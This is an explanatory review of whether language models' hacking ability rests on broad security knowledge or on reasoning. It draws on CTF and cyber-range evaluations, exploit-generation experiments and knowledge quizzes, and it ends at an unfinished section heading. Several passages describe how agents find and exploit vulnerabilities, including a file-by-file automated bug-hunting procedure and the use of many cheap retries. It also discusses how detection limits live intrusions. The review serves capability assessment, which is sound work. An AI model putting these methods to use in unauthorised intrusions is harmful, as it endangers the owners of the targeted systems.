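# Knowledge and reasoning in the offensive-security capability of language models

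## What an attack requires, and what counts as knowledge or reasoning

Offensive security is the practice of breaking into computer systems or finding ways to do so. Criminals and state agencies do it to steal or spy. Penetration testers do it under contract, so that a system's owner can fix its weaknesses before an intruder finds them. Since 2023, researchers have also given this work to large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and produce text, code and commands on request. The models have improved quickly. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a set of expert-level hacking puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at them 73% of the time.

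One explanation for language models' success in offensive security is that attacking computers depends more on broad knowledge than on deep reasoning. Security practitioners publish a great deal about flaws, techniques and tools, and training on public text exposes a model to more of it than any person could read. Whether this explanation is right depends on what an attack involves and what knowledge and reasoning each contribute to it.

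### The course of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Programming mistakes are the familiar source, but in *Vulnerability*, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, also includes configuration decisions, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. NIST, the US standards institute, extends the term to weak procedures and internal controls in its glossary entry *vulnerability*. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability.

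Defenders often describe an intrusion using a seven-stage scheme from the arms company Lockheed Martin. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adopted it for testing models at Google DeepMind. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target. Weaponization is the preparation of a harmful file or program, and delivery gets it to the target, for instance by email. In exploitation, the attacker uses the vulnerability. Installation leaves something behind that maintains access, and command and control gives the attacker a channel to the compromised machine. The last stage, "actions on objectives", covers whatever the attacker came to do, such as copying files or encrypting them for ransom.

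MITRE, a US non-profit, sorts the same behaviour by purpose instead of by order. Its ATT&CK catalogue lists 15 attacker goals, including stealing account names and passwords, gaining higher permissions and hiding from defenders. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the catalogue lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under these goals for business systems alone. Much of what attackers do therefore has a name and a public description, although the catalogue can include only behaviour that someone has noticed.

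Finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and moving through the network are separate jobs within an intrusion. Finding a vulnerability means establishing that a flaw exists, by reading source code, sending a program strange inputs, or comparing a server's version number with a list of known flaws. Exploiting it means using the flaw to produce an effect, such as access to an account. Other protections can prevent this even when the flaw is real. Moving through the network afterwards, or lateral movement, is mostly exploration, because an intruder who controls one machine must learn which accounts and connections lead to the next. MITRE's *Lateral Movement* notes that intruders may do this with legitimate passwords and the operating system's own tools. A long stretch of an intrusion can therefore involve no new vulnerability.

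Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, describe the whole attack as a search. The tester first surveys everything that might be open to attack, then explores a promising path in depth, deciding throughout which path to pursue and when to give one up.

### Known flaws and unknown ones

A publicly disclosed flaw usually receives an entry, called a CVE, in the catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A one-day vulnerability has been disclosed, but some owners have not yet patched it. A zero-day vulnerability is one the vendor does not know of. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) uses the terms in nearly this way, but usage varies. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* gives three meanings of "zero-day vulnerability": one that neither the vendor nor the public knows of, one that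 becomes public before the vendor hears of it, and one that becomes public before a fix exists. It defines "zero-day exploit" and "zero-day attack" separately, with three meanings each.

One-days and zero-days differ greatly in how much a model could have learned about them in training. A one-day has a public description, often a patch that shows where the flaw was, and sometimes a published exploit, any of which may be in the training data. Nobody has published an account of a true zero-day, but thousands of documents may describe the same general kind of flaw, so even a new flaw is rarely new in every respect.

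### Models, agents and tests

Some models answer at once. Others, called reasoning models, first write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", which takes more computation. Test-time compute is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a model may produce while working on one task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to the use of intermediate steps and to other refinements made after the initial training, more than to larger models. Whether reasoning models really reason is in dispute. Happe and Cito cite contested research according to which these models have only become better at matching patterns. But an attack depends on behaviour, and one can observe whether a model revises its plan when a result goes against it without knowing what happens inside the model.

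An agent is a language model that runs tools, reads their output and continues without a person directing each step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and prompts. Typically, the model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. Either the model or the scaffold can therefore cause a failure.

Most experiments use one of two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) trace the format to the 1993 DEF CON hacker conference. CTF subjects include web applications, cryptography and the analysis of programs whose source code the player does not have. Deng and colleagues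 warn that designers make these challenges solvable, with a single path to the flag, while a real system may have no usable flaw. AISI adds that even the expert challenges test skills in isolation.

A cyber range, a simulated network for running multi-step attacks, comes closer to a real intrusion. AISI's corporate range has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. But according to Deng and colleagues, even the most realistic environment they used omits time pressure and the deception of employees.

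Contamination is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, which can make recall look like skill. Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges to avoid it. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, speed or scale from using AI, compared with the same attacker working without it. Uplift need not come from knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues list the expertise that a stage of an attack requires as one burden on the attacker, along with time, labour and the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets.

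### Recall, application, execution and chaining

Technical knowledge is what a person or model can recall about vulnerability classes, particular flaws, products, techniques and tool syntax. Ji and colleagues define it similarly, including the signs of a flaw in code but excluding security regulations. Recall is the first of four abilities that an attack draws on. Application is recognising which piece of knowledge fits the case. Execution is carrying out a chosen step correctly, with the right tool, target and syntax. Chaining, or multi-step reasoning, is choosing, ordering and revising actions towards a goal when the next step depends on earlier results.

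An ordinary repair job shows all four. Suppose a library has moved its website to a new server, and visitors to the catalogue page now get a 403 error. The administrator recalls that 403 means the server understood the request and refused it, usually because of wrong file permissions or a configuration rule. Applying this to her case, she concludes that permissions are the likelier cause, because the other pages load and a colleague copied the catalogue folder separately under his own account. Execution is then changing the permissions on that folder alone, with a command in the correct form. A mistake in the folder's name would leave the fault in place or open something private to the public.

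The error persists. She reads the server's log, drops her first theory, and finds an old rule that admits only visitors from the library's former building. She corrects the rule and tests the page again from outside. No single step was hard, but they form a chain because each depended on what she found in the previous one.

An administrator with twenty years of experience might have opened the log first and skipped a hundred irrelevant lines without being able to explain how she knew to do so. This is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has written down. Deng and colleagues describe something similar when they attribute human testers' sense of when to abandon a path to "intuition built from experience", for which they find no equivalent in agents. A model cannot learn this kind of skill from text, but it might acquire some of it through practice, since developers also train models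 by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this method for mathematics and code.

These abilities are hard to separate. "Check the permissions, then the log, then the access rules" could appear in any troubleshooting guide, and someone who had memorised the guide would do exactly what the administrator did. To an observer, a memorised routine and a reasoned diagnosis look the same until a fault arises that the guide does not cover. Published solutions to hacking puzzles make the two even harder to tell apart because, as Happe and Cito observe, they often set out the reasoning along with the steps, so a model can learn to imitate the argument as well as repeat the conclusion. Reasoning can also make up for missing knowledge. For example, an administrator who had forgotten what 403 means could work out much of it from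 the log.

Failed attacks are also hard to sort into failures of knowledge and failures of reasoning. Deng and colleagues read the records of 200 failed runs by five agent systems and divided the failures into two classes. If the agent had named the right approach but then issued a malformed command or lacked a tool, they counted a capability gap. If it had already used its tools successfully but then lost track of a password it had found, or committed to one path too early, they counted a planning failure. Capability gaps made up 42% of the failures and planning failures 58%. The sorting is useful, but its first class combines missing knowledge with faulty execution, and losing a password could reflect limited memory as much as poor reasoning. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) identifies another problem. An agent that misidentifies the software on a server can't attack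 it properly, so the test records a failure at exploitation even though the agent may have been able to exploit the software if it had identified it correctly.

### The thesis in two strengths

The weak form of the thesis is that broad knowledge suffices for most ordinary attacks, those that use known flaws, careless configuration and stolen passwords against common products. On this view, an attacker still has to apply the knowledge, but mostly by recognising familiar patterns, and the attack chains are short or follow a known routine. Happe and Cito defend a similar view. They limit it to practitioners, who reuse known weaknesses in one network after another, and exclude researchers who look for new ones.

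The strong form of the claim is that knowledge, not reasoning, limits capability in general. On this view, a model that fails at a long intrusion or against an unfamiliar target fails because it lacks facts. It should succeed once given those facts, and better reasoning without new facts should change little.

The weak form is a claim about what is enough, and the strong form is a claim about what is scarce, so the same finding can support one and undermine the other. If models already know nearly everything that an ordinary attack requires, that supports the weak form but counts against the strong form, because knowledge that models have in plenty can hardly be what limits them.

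Success against common targets by models using little test-time compute would support the weak form, as would records of real intrusions that consist mostly of catalogued techniques. Models that could state the relevant facts but still failed on everyday systems would be evidence against it. Ji and colleagues report a mild version of that failure in CTFKnow, a quiz on which five older models were far better at recognising correct answers than at matching knowledge to a scenario.

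The most direct test of the strong form is to add knowledge and change nothing else. Deng and colleagues gave an agent the tool documentation it lacked, and its completion rate on a set of web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* reviews earlier studies in which models were much less successful at writing exploits when they had no description of the vulnerability. This second finding is weaker support than it appears, because a description supplies a fact but also tells the agent where to look, so the agent skips the search that would have tested its reasoning.

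The strong form would be undermined if agents failed even when they had the relevant facts. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a study of penetration-testing agents, comes close to showing this. Extra memory improved neither of the two systems tested, and where the cause of failure could be inspected, the agent had evidence for a way forward in its own transcript but did not act on it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security agents, likewise found that agents strong in tool use but weak in planning tended to get stuck, though its planning scores are the surveyors' own ratings. Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse of their documentation test by adding a way to estimate how hard a path would be. The rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps did not change.

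AISI found that more test-time compute improved results on its ranges. These gains also seem to count against the strong form, since working longer adds nothing to what a model learned in training. They are not a pure measure of reasoning, however, because an agent that works longer also collects more facts about its target and makes more attempts. Success on targets with no published information would be better evidence, provided that the flaw does not closely resemble a well-documented one. *Big Enough to Break Out* therefore calls for tests with answers that no model has been trained on.

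The answer may also change from one generation of models to the next. Deng and colleagues consider weak knowledge of security tools a temporary limit that newer models have largely overcome, and difficulty with long-range planning a lasting one that better models alone will not remove. The first judgement fits their finding that the gap between agent systems narrowed with a newer model. On the web challenges, the best system scored 44% higher than the worst with GPT-4o (2024), but only 22.5% higher with GPT-5 (2025). The second judgement is a forecast that results from later models could disprove.

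## Why attacking computers may reward broad knowledge

The knowledge explanation starts from the observation that attackers mostly look for known kinds of flaw in widely used software. A particular attack may still depend on an obscure fact about one product. Such facts are spread across so many specialisms that no person learns more than a small part of them, whereas a language model learns something about nearly every specialism.

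### Familiar flaws in similar systems

Google's records show that attackers often repeat themselves even with zero-days, which are by definition new to the vendor. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) covered a record number of zero-days and found attackers succeeding with the same kinds of flaw and the same techniques as in earlier years, against the same parts of software. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* counted 41 zero-days in 2022, of which 17 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Both reviews date from before attackers had capable language models and cover only detected attacks. Exploits built on unfamiliar techniques are probably harder to detect, so the records may exaggerate the repetition.

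Happe and Cito argue that everyday penetration testing is largely pattern-matching. In the simplest case, a tester matches a server's version number to a known flaw, takes a published exploit, fills in the details of the target and checks whether the output looks right. They extend the idea to strategy. A tester who finds one outdated login setting infers that the whole network is set up the way networks were ten years ago, and picks attacks that used to work on such networks.

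Broad knowledge helps an attacker only if targets resemble one another. Happe and Cito cite an industry estimate that over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies use Microsoft's Active Directory to manage accounts and permissions. They also cite interviews in which testers reported finding the same insecure configurations in one assignment after another. Websites vary more, although those built with the same framework often share weaknesses. Happe and Cito also write that a language model copes better than a fixed program when its information about the network goes out of date, for instance after a failed attack has locked an account. A wrong guess is also often only a minor setback, because human testers work by testing hypotheses too.

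Happe and Cito present all this as speculation. They base it partly on the 13 years one of them spent as a professional tester, and it is hard to check because few studies have examined how testers make decisions.

### Facts that no one person has

Thomas and Erin Ptacek's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) makes a similar argument about researchers who look for new flaws, a group Happe and Cito left out. The essay is written from the perspective of Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living. Its main example is font code.

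Ptacek recalls that exploit writers in the 1990s traded hard-won knowledge of how processors and operating systems worked. Within a decade, the best of them also knew obscure details of the software that draws text on a screen, such as how it arranged its data in memory and how its developers had compiled it. They learned these details because font code handles a lot of data that an attacker can supply, and because attackers could use it to gain reliable control of a program once they had corrupted its memory. They had no interest in fonts themselves, and Ptacek compares learning about them to getting top marks in organic chemistry only to get into medical school.

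Few people would make that effort for anything less valuable than a web browser. Ptacek therefore attributes much of the safety of routers, printers and other unglamorous targets to a shortage of expert attention. He thinks a model ends that shortage because it has already absorbed every documented type of flaw and a vast amount of source code, and it encodes how the parts of a large program connect.

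Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes from experience that AI tools can detect when curl misuses another project's library or departs from a network protocol's specification, because their knowledge covers the library and the protocol as well as the code they are analyzing. He lists this as one way they differ from older analysis tools.

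Another of Ptacek's examples is less convincing. About a dozen years ago, somebody discovered that three obscure, long-standing details of Rails, a popular framework for building websites, combined to let outsiders run their own code on sites that used it. Ptacek believes that a model trained on the world's public web code already understands such things and only needs to be asked. But the Rails case is old and famous, so a model that explains it today may be repeating what others wrote afterwards. Some programmers must have known one or another of the details beforehand without seeing what they made possible together, which suggests that the difficulty lay in combining them.

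### Many cheap attempts

The other half of Ptacek's case, besides knowledge, is that an exploit either works or fails, so a program can check each attempt, and an agent will keep trying for as long as someone pays for it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described to him a procedure that depends on this. For each file in a project, a short script asks the model to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from that file. The model then receives each of the resulting reports and has to verify that the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole procedure at almost 100%. Changing the starting file sends each run along a different route through the code, which makes the runs less likely to fail in the same way.

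Repetition can make up for a low chance of success on each attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Happe and Cito describe an experiment in which the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model part of the Linux kernel's file-sharing code and told it which type of flaw to look for. The model identified a previously unknown vulnerability in 8 of 100 runs. At 8% a run, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. A model that makes many mediocre attempts may therefore find the same flaw as an expert with one good idea.

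Someone or something still has to recognise which attempts succeeded. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a nearly perfect check for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it. A standard tool detects the violation as it happens. All 112 of the Firefox flaws that they reported after testing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, proved genuine. They have no equivalent check for logic flaws, in which the program runs normally but does something its designers meant to forbid, such as letting in a user without a password. A model or a person has to judge what the designers intended, so making many attempts produces many claims that somebody has to read.

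### When a wrong action ends the search

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026) states more exactly when repeated attempts can replace insight. An agent must be able to search the possible solutions without human help, and it needs a fast, accurate way to check whether it has found one.

Writing exploits meets both conditions. Heelan gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, and asked for exploits in six scenarios with different protections and goals. An exploit passed if it made the interpreter do something it normally cannot do. The agents wrote over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and the hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and about $50 of computation. Heelan cautions that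 the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex.

An attacker can do all of this on a private machine, where nobody sees the failures. Heelan contrasts this with breaking into someone else's network, moving through it, keeping access and copying data out. For those tasks, part of the search has to happen in the real environment, where a single wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation.

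Extra attempts help much less under those conditions. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a detection that ends the attack. The chance of success is then at most 1 in 6, however long the attacker continues. On a private machine, with the same 1% chance per attempt and no risk of detection, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of success. Happe and Cito see the same problem in covert penetration tests. Agents find different weaknesses from one run to the next, so a tester would like to run them repeatedly, but doing so may set off an alarm.

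AISI's simulated networks leave this difficulty out. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that they had no active defenders, no security monitoring and no penalty for actions that would raise an alarm in a real company. An attacker must complete a long chain of steps but can make mistakes without consequence, and in that respect the networks resemble Heelan's private machine more than a live intrusion.

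Public evidence about live intrusions is lacking, so Heelan suggests watching a related job, that of the engineers who keep large online services running. Like intruders, these engineers face actions they cannot undo, such as deleting a live database. If companies start selling agents that do this job unaided, he would expect the same models to be able to do much of the work inside a victim's network. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated the job.

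Broad knowledge may be worth more in a live intrusion than on a private machine, because an attacker who knows what networks usually look like needs fewer attempts. The other half of Ptacek's case, that retries are easy and unlimited, does not carry over to live intrusions.

### The case for general improvement

Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, instead attribute Mythos Preview's ability to attack computers to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the company did not explicitly train the model to do so. According to The Decoder, AISI similarly regards the gains in hacking as a by-product.

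The best evidence for this is how quickly models have improved. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but when Anthropic had it write exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which followed within months, succeeded 181 times. The stock of published attack techniques cannot have grown much in the meantime, and the older model had evidently learned enough of it to recognise flaws. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is much faster than published security knowledge grows.

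But the two explanations overlap. Skill with code is partly knowledge of how programs usually go wrong, and a newer model may also have learned more facts or become better at recalling them when needed. Comparing two whole models cannot separate these possibilities. The comparison also has no bearing on the weak form of the thesis, because breaking into a modern browser is not an ordinary attack.

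Ptacek's critics object on other grounds. The researcher he considers the smartest he knows agreed that agents would produce working zero-days in practically everything, but expected them to be variations on well-documented themes. Researchers have never written down much of their technique, and it remains to be seen whether agents can rediscover it. Anyone who makes this objection accepts much of the knowledge explanation, because they attribute what models can do now to published knowledge and predict that models will struggle where the publications stop. Ptacek answers that most exploit development is not new science, and that his most consequential findings tended to be the boring ones.

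Heelan's hardest scenario is a single case and offers only a little evidence on this question. GPT-5.2 solved it with a chain of seven function calls that was new to Heelan and that he could not find described online. He would not be surprised if CTF players and professionals already knew the technique but had never written it down. If they did, the agent rediscovered an undocumented technique by searching for a solution. However, all the exploits in his experiment relied on known gaps in the protections, and only the combinations were new. The technique may also have been in the training data even though Heelan could not find it online.

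Another of Ptacek's acquaintances, who works for a large vendor, thought that layers of protection would keep flaws hard to exploit even after they became easy to find. This person also expected the best results to come from people who could give agents specialised analysis tools. Ptacek sees each layer as another instance of the same problem. Mythos Preview's record so far partly supports both views. It has broken through several layers on some targets, but it could not exploit the Linux kernel remotely after several thousand scans.

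### What "pattern-matching" leaves out

Much of the disagreement depends on how broadly people define "pattern-matching". In Ptacek's full account, a researcher matches code against known types of flaw, then solves constraints to find out whether the flaw is reachable and exploitable. Solving those constraints looks a lot like reasoning.

Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space meant for 100 characters without checking its length. Anyone who has read an introduction to secure programming will recognise the danger, but it matters only if a longer name can reach that code. Eleven of the twelve routes there may shorten the name first. The twelfth may leave it alone, but only for customers imported from an old database, and the import may reject some of the characters an attack would need. To find out whether an outsider can trigger the flaw, a researcher has to trace every route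 and look for one input that meets all the conditions. Knowledge helps her guess the conditions, but she can't get the answer from knowledge alone because it depends on how the parts of this particular program interact.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The damaging code could run only if one number was both below one value and above another, which looked impossible. Mythos Preview found that it was possible, because computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers differ by too much. Wrap-around is a textbook hazard that the model needed to recall, but it also had to work out that the hazard mattered at this point in this program. Repetition helped too, as the team ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times.

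Stenberg's team at curl has seen models recognise faults much better than they judge the consequences. In November 2026 a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The scanner had therefore found real faults in 41 of 45 cases but misjudged the importance of most of them. Many were problems no user had ever encountered. The confirmation rate was low partly because the project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. But the team also accepted only one of five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities from an earlier scan with Mythos Preview.

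Happe and Cito use "pattern-matching" just as loosely. They apply it to a tester who infers the state of a network from one old setting and chooses an attack to suit, but the tester is also forming a hypothesis and acting on it. If the term covers every inference from experience, no result could count against the claim that hacking is pattern-matching.

### Where the explanations predict different results

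If models work mainly from published patterns, they should find new examples of known kinds of flaw but hardly ever a new kind. This has happened at curl, where AI tools led to between 200 and 300 fixes in less than a year but, as Stenberg notes, reported no vulnerability of a new type. This is weak evidence, because curl is only one program and human researchers rarely discover new types of flaw either.

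A shared stock of patterns should also lead different people to the same flaws. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026), a member of the Linux kernel's security list, writes that duplicate reports, which the list had never seen before, now arrive daily. Over about two years, reports also rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and most are now correct. But more reports would produce more duplicates however the flaws were found, and Google had already noted in 2022 that different attackers and researchers often found the same flaws.

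Software that few people have written about would be a better test of whether knowledge matters most. If it does, an agent should do markedly worse on such software even with the source code and plenty of time. Happe and Cito cite a result that supports the importance of knowledge. On AutoPenBench, a set of hacking challenges from 2024, models could solve a challenge if blog posts and walkthroughs covered similar tasks well. But those models are now old, and well-documented tasks may simply be easier.

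The explanations also lead to different predictions about specialised models. If knowledge is what counts, a modest model with extra training on security texts should rival a stronger general one. Outsiders have found this hard to check because developers typically keep such models private, and some of the public ones cannot use tools.

If gains in hacking ability come from general improvement, a model that gets better at ordinary programming and at long unsupervised tasks should get better at hacking too, without any new security material. If the gains come from knowledge, they should rise with scores on tests of security facts and level off once models know nearly everything in print.

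## What models know, and what happens when knowledge is added or removed

If a lack of security knowledge holds models back, adding it should make them better attackers and removing it should make them worse. Researchers have tried both, and have also quizzed models to measure what they already know.

### A quiz made from solved puzzles

Ji and colleagues built their quiz, CTFKnow, from the write-ups that players often publish after a CTF competition to explain how they solved the challenges. They collected more than 10,000 write-ups from over 700 competitions and kept the 1,084 that described the challenge, had at least 30 lines and did not depend on pictures or outside links. GPT-4 extracted up to two pieces of knowledge from each write-up. Each piece consists of a scenario, a method of attack and an example of the input an attacker would use. A DeepSeek model then discarded every piece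 that did not match its write-up.

GPT-4 then turned each piece into a single-choice question with four options, using the scenario as the question and the method or example as the correct answer. After another round of filtering by DeepSeek's model, 1,996 questions remained. Two authors checked a sample of 323 by hand and found slight inaccuracies in two questions.

The team also made an open-ended version of each question by changing "which of the following" to "what" and deleting the options. In one question, a server runs a visitor's command but reveals only whether the command succeeded. The model has to pick the command that would show whether certain files exist in the single-choice version, and write that command in the open-ended one. GPT-4 Turbo marked the open-ended answers and accepted one only if, without any changes, it would have the same effect as the reference answer.

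Five models took the whole quiz. Five undergraduates who play CTF each answered a sample of 90 single-choice and 30 open-ended questions in two hours.

The single-choice scores need correcting because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right on average. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, the expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. This correction lowers GPT-4o's score from 87.8% to about 84%. It scored 50.7% on the open-ended questions, so the gap between the two formats narrows from 37 points to 33.

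| Test-taker | Single-choice score | Corrected for guessing | Open-ended score | Open-ended score as a share of the corrected one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 84% | 50.7% | 61% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 86.5% | 82% | 36.8% | 45% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.9% | 81% | 51.9% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.2% | 72% | 35.4% | 49% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79.2% | 72% | 30.4% | 42% |
| Undergraduates | 63.3% | 51% | 32.7% | 64% |

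Ji and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but match it poorly to specific scenarios. The comparison between Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo supports this conclusion. Both recognise the right answer to single-choice questions about equally often, yet GPT-4 Turbo scores 15 points higher when the models have to produce an answer themselves.

However, recognising an answer also takes less knowledge than producing it. The library administrator in the earlier example might pick the right command out of four but be unable to type it from memory. Her recall would then be incomplete, though she might easily see that the command fits the case. Some of the 33 points may likewise reflect incomplete recall in GPT-4o.

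The design of the quiz probably also widens the gap. A nearly correct command scores nothing, although an agent could run it, read the error message and fix it. Some questions may also be vague without the options. GPT-4 wrote the incorrect options for the single-choice questions, and if a model can rule out the implausible ones, it will beat random guessing and the correction above is too small. Changing the marker to a model called Qwen also raised GPT-4 Turbo's open-ended score slightly, from 51.9% to 55.3%.

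The students kept 64% of their corrected score when the options were removed, the same share as GPT-4 Turbo, so a large drop on this quiz does not point to a weakness peculiar to language models. The comparison is rough, because the students had only a minute per question and people, not a model, marked their open-ended answers.

GPT-4o correctly answered nearly 80% of the open-ended questions from the easiest challenges and about 45% of those from the hardest. This could mean that the model has trouble applying what it knows in complicated scenarios, or equally that hard challenges depend on rarer facts.

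All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of what current models know. The method's limits would remain with newer models, and they also apply to other benchmarks besides CTFKnow. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The computer-security part, WMDP-cyber, has almost 2,000 questions with four options each. Some include code, and a model can get these wrong because it doesn't know what a function does or because it loses track of the steps. Correct answers are also ambiguous evidence of practical ability, since the model never has to find a target, run a tool or recover from an error.

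Comparing quiz scores with hacking results across models also fails to show what knowledge contributes. Ji and colleagues note that the models with the best single-choice scores also do best on general tests, so their success at hacking may not come from knowledge. Measuring its contribution requires changing the knowledge while keeping the model the same.

### Telling an agent about the flaw

The best-known experiment on adding or removing knowledge gave an agent the public description of a vulnerability or withheld it. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, collected 15 known flaws in websites, container software and Python packages and set up isolated copies of the vulnerable software. Their agent was only 91 lines of code and had a browser, a command line, a code interpreter and web search.

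The agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five tries when it had the CVE description, and one (7%) when it didn't.

As in the exploit-writing studies discussed earlier, the agent also learned from the description where to look. Fang and colleagues partly separated this benefit from the value of the facts themselves. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. This suggests the description helped with the exploit as well as the search.

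The numbers are too small to be sure. With the description, a single try succeeded 40% of the time. If the agent without the description identified each of the five flaws in only one of its tries, that rate would produce two successful exploits on average, and one or none by chance about a third of the time.

Without the description, the agent took nearly as many actions as with it, about 21 compared with 24, but it tended to use them on one kind of attack. In one case it listed several kinds that might work. It would then typically try different versions of one, such as an attack on the site's database, and never go back to the others. It evidently knew that the alternatives existed, so more facts of that sort would not have helped.

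Rohlf (2024) argues in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that the experiment gave the agent much more than descriptions of the flaws. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws. The official catalogue entries linked to these exploits, most of which were only a few lines long, so an agent with web search could have copied them. Rohlf also gave GPT-4 the description of the container flaw without web search, and it failed to write the exploit because the description omits a detail that the public exploits contain.

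Rohlf's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since Fang and colleagues did not release their prompts, code or transcripts. If he is right, the experiment provides little evidence about whether GPT-4 could devise an exploit. It still supports the weak form of the thesis, because combining existing material, as Rohlf says GPT-4 did, may be all an attacker needs to exploit a disclosed flaw on an unpatched system.

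The results for the other models in the experiment count against the strong form. Fang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and eight open models the same descriptions and the same kind of agent, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. Those models appeared to be much worse at using tools, and the descriptions didn't make up for whatever they lacked.

### Planning and documents compared

The same four researchers and several colleagues then tried to make up for the missing description by replacing the single agent with a team (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). A planning agent explores the website and decides what to try. A manager agent passes the work to specialists, most of which deal with one kind of web flaw. The researchers gave each specialist five or six documents from the web about its subject.

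The researchers tested the team of agents on 14 web vulnerabilities that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. All 14 had CVE entries, so they were one-days that the researchers concealed from the agents, not zero-days as the paper's title says. The team exploited 42% of them in at least one of five tries. A single agent without a description exploited half as many. *AutoPentest* (2025), another paper on hacking agents, gives the team's result as 53% of 15 flaws, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

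Zhu and colleagues then tested the team without the documents, with one generic agent in place of the specialists, and finally without the planner, so that the system chose specialists at random. They report the losses mostly as ratios, so the success rates below are approximations calculated from those ratios.

| Version of the team | Success on a single try | Success in at least one of five tries |
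|---|---|---|
| Complete | 18% | 42% |
| Without the documents | 9% | 34% |
| With one generic agent in place of the specialists | 9% | 21% |
| Without the planner | 1% | 7% |

The documents doubled the chance that a given try would work, but they did little to extend the range of flaws GPT-4 could exploit. With 14 flaws, the difference between 42% and 34% is about one flaw. GPT-4 had presumably already learned most of what the documents contained, and access to them made it use the right technique more consistently. An attacker who can retry freely would therefore gain little from the documents, though one who gets a single chance would gain more.

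Removing the planner did far more damage than removing the documents. Happe and Cito's review of the field understates the difference because it compares a sixfold benefit from planning over five tries with a twofold benefit from the documents on a single try. On a single try, the factors are 13 for planning and 2.1 for the documents, and over five tries they are 6 and about 1.25.

But removing the planner was a more severe change than removing the documents. Specialists were then chosen at random, so the right one may never have been used, whereas GPT-4 without the documents still had everything it had learned in training. The experiment shows that planning helped more than the documents did for a model that already knew the basics, but it can't show how planning compares with knowing those basics.

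Two of the flaws that the team failed to exploit lay behind addresses on the site that were hard to discover. No general document could have supplied these addresses, and one appeared nowhere on the website or in the software's public documentation. An agent can find such an address only by probing the target, and Zhu and colleagues suggest making the specialists search for hidden addresses more systematically.

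### Looking things up during an attack

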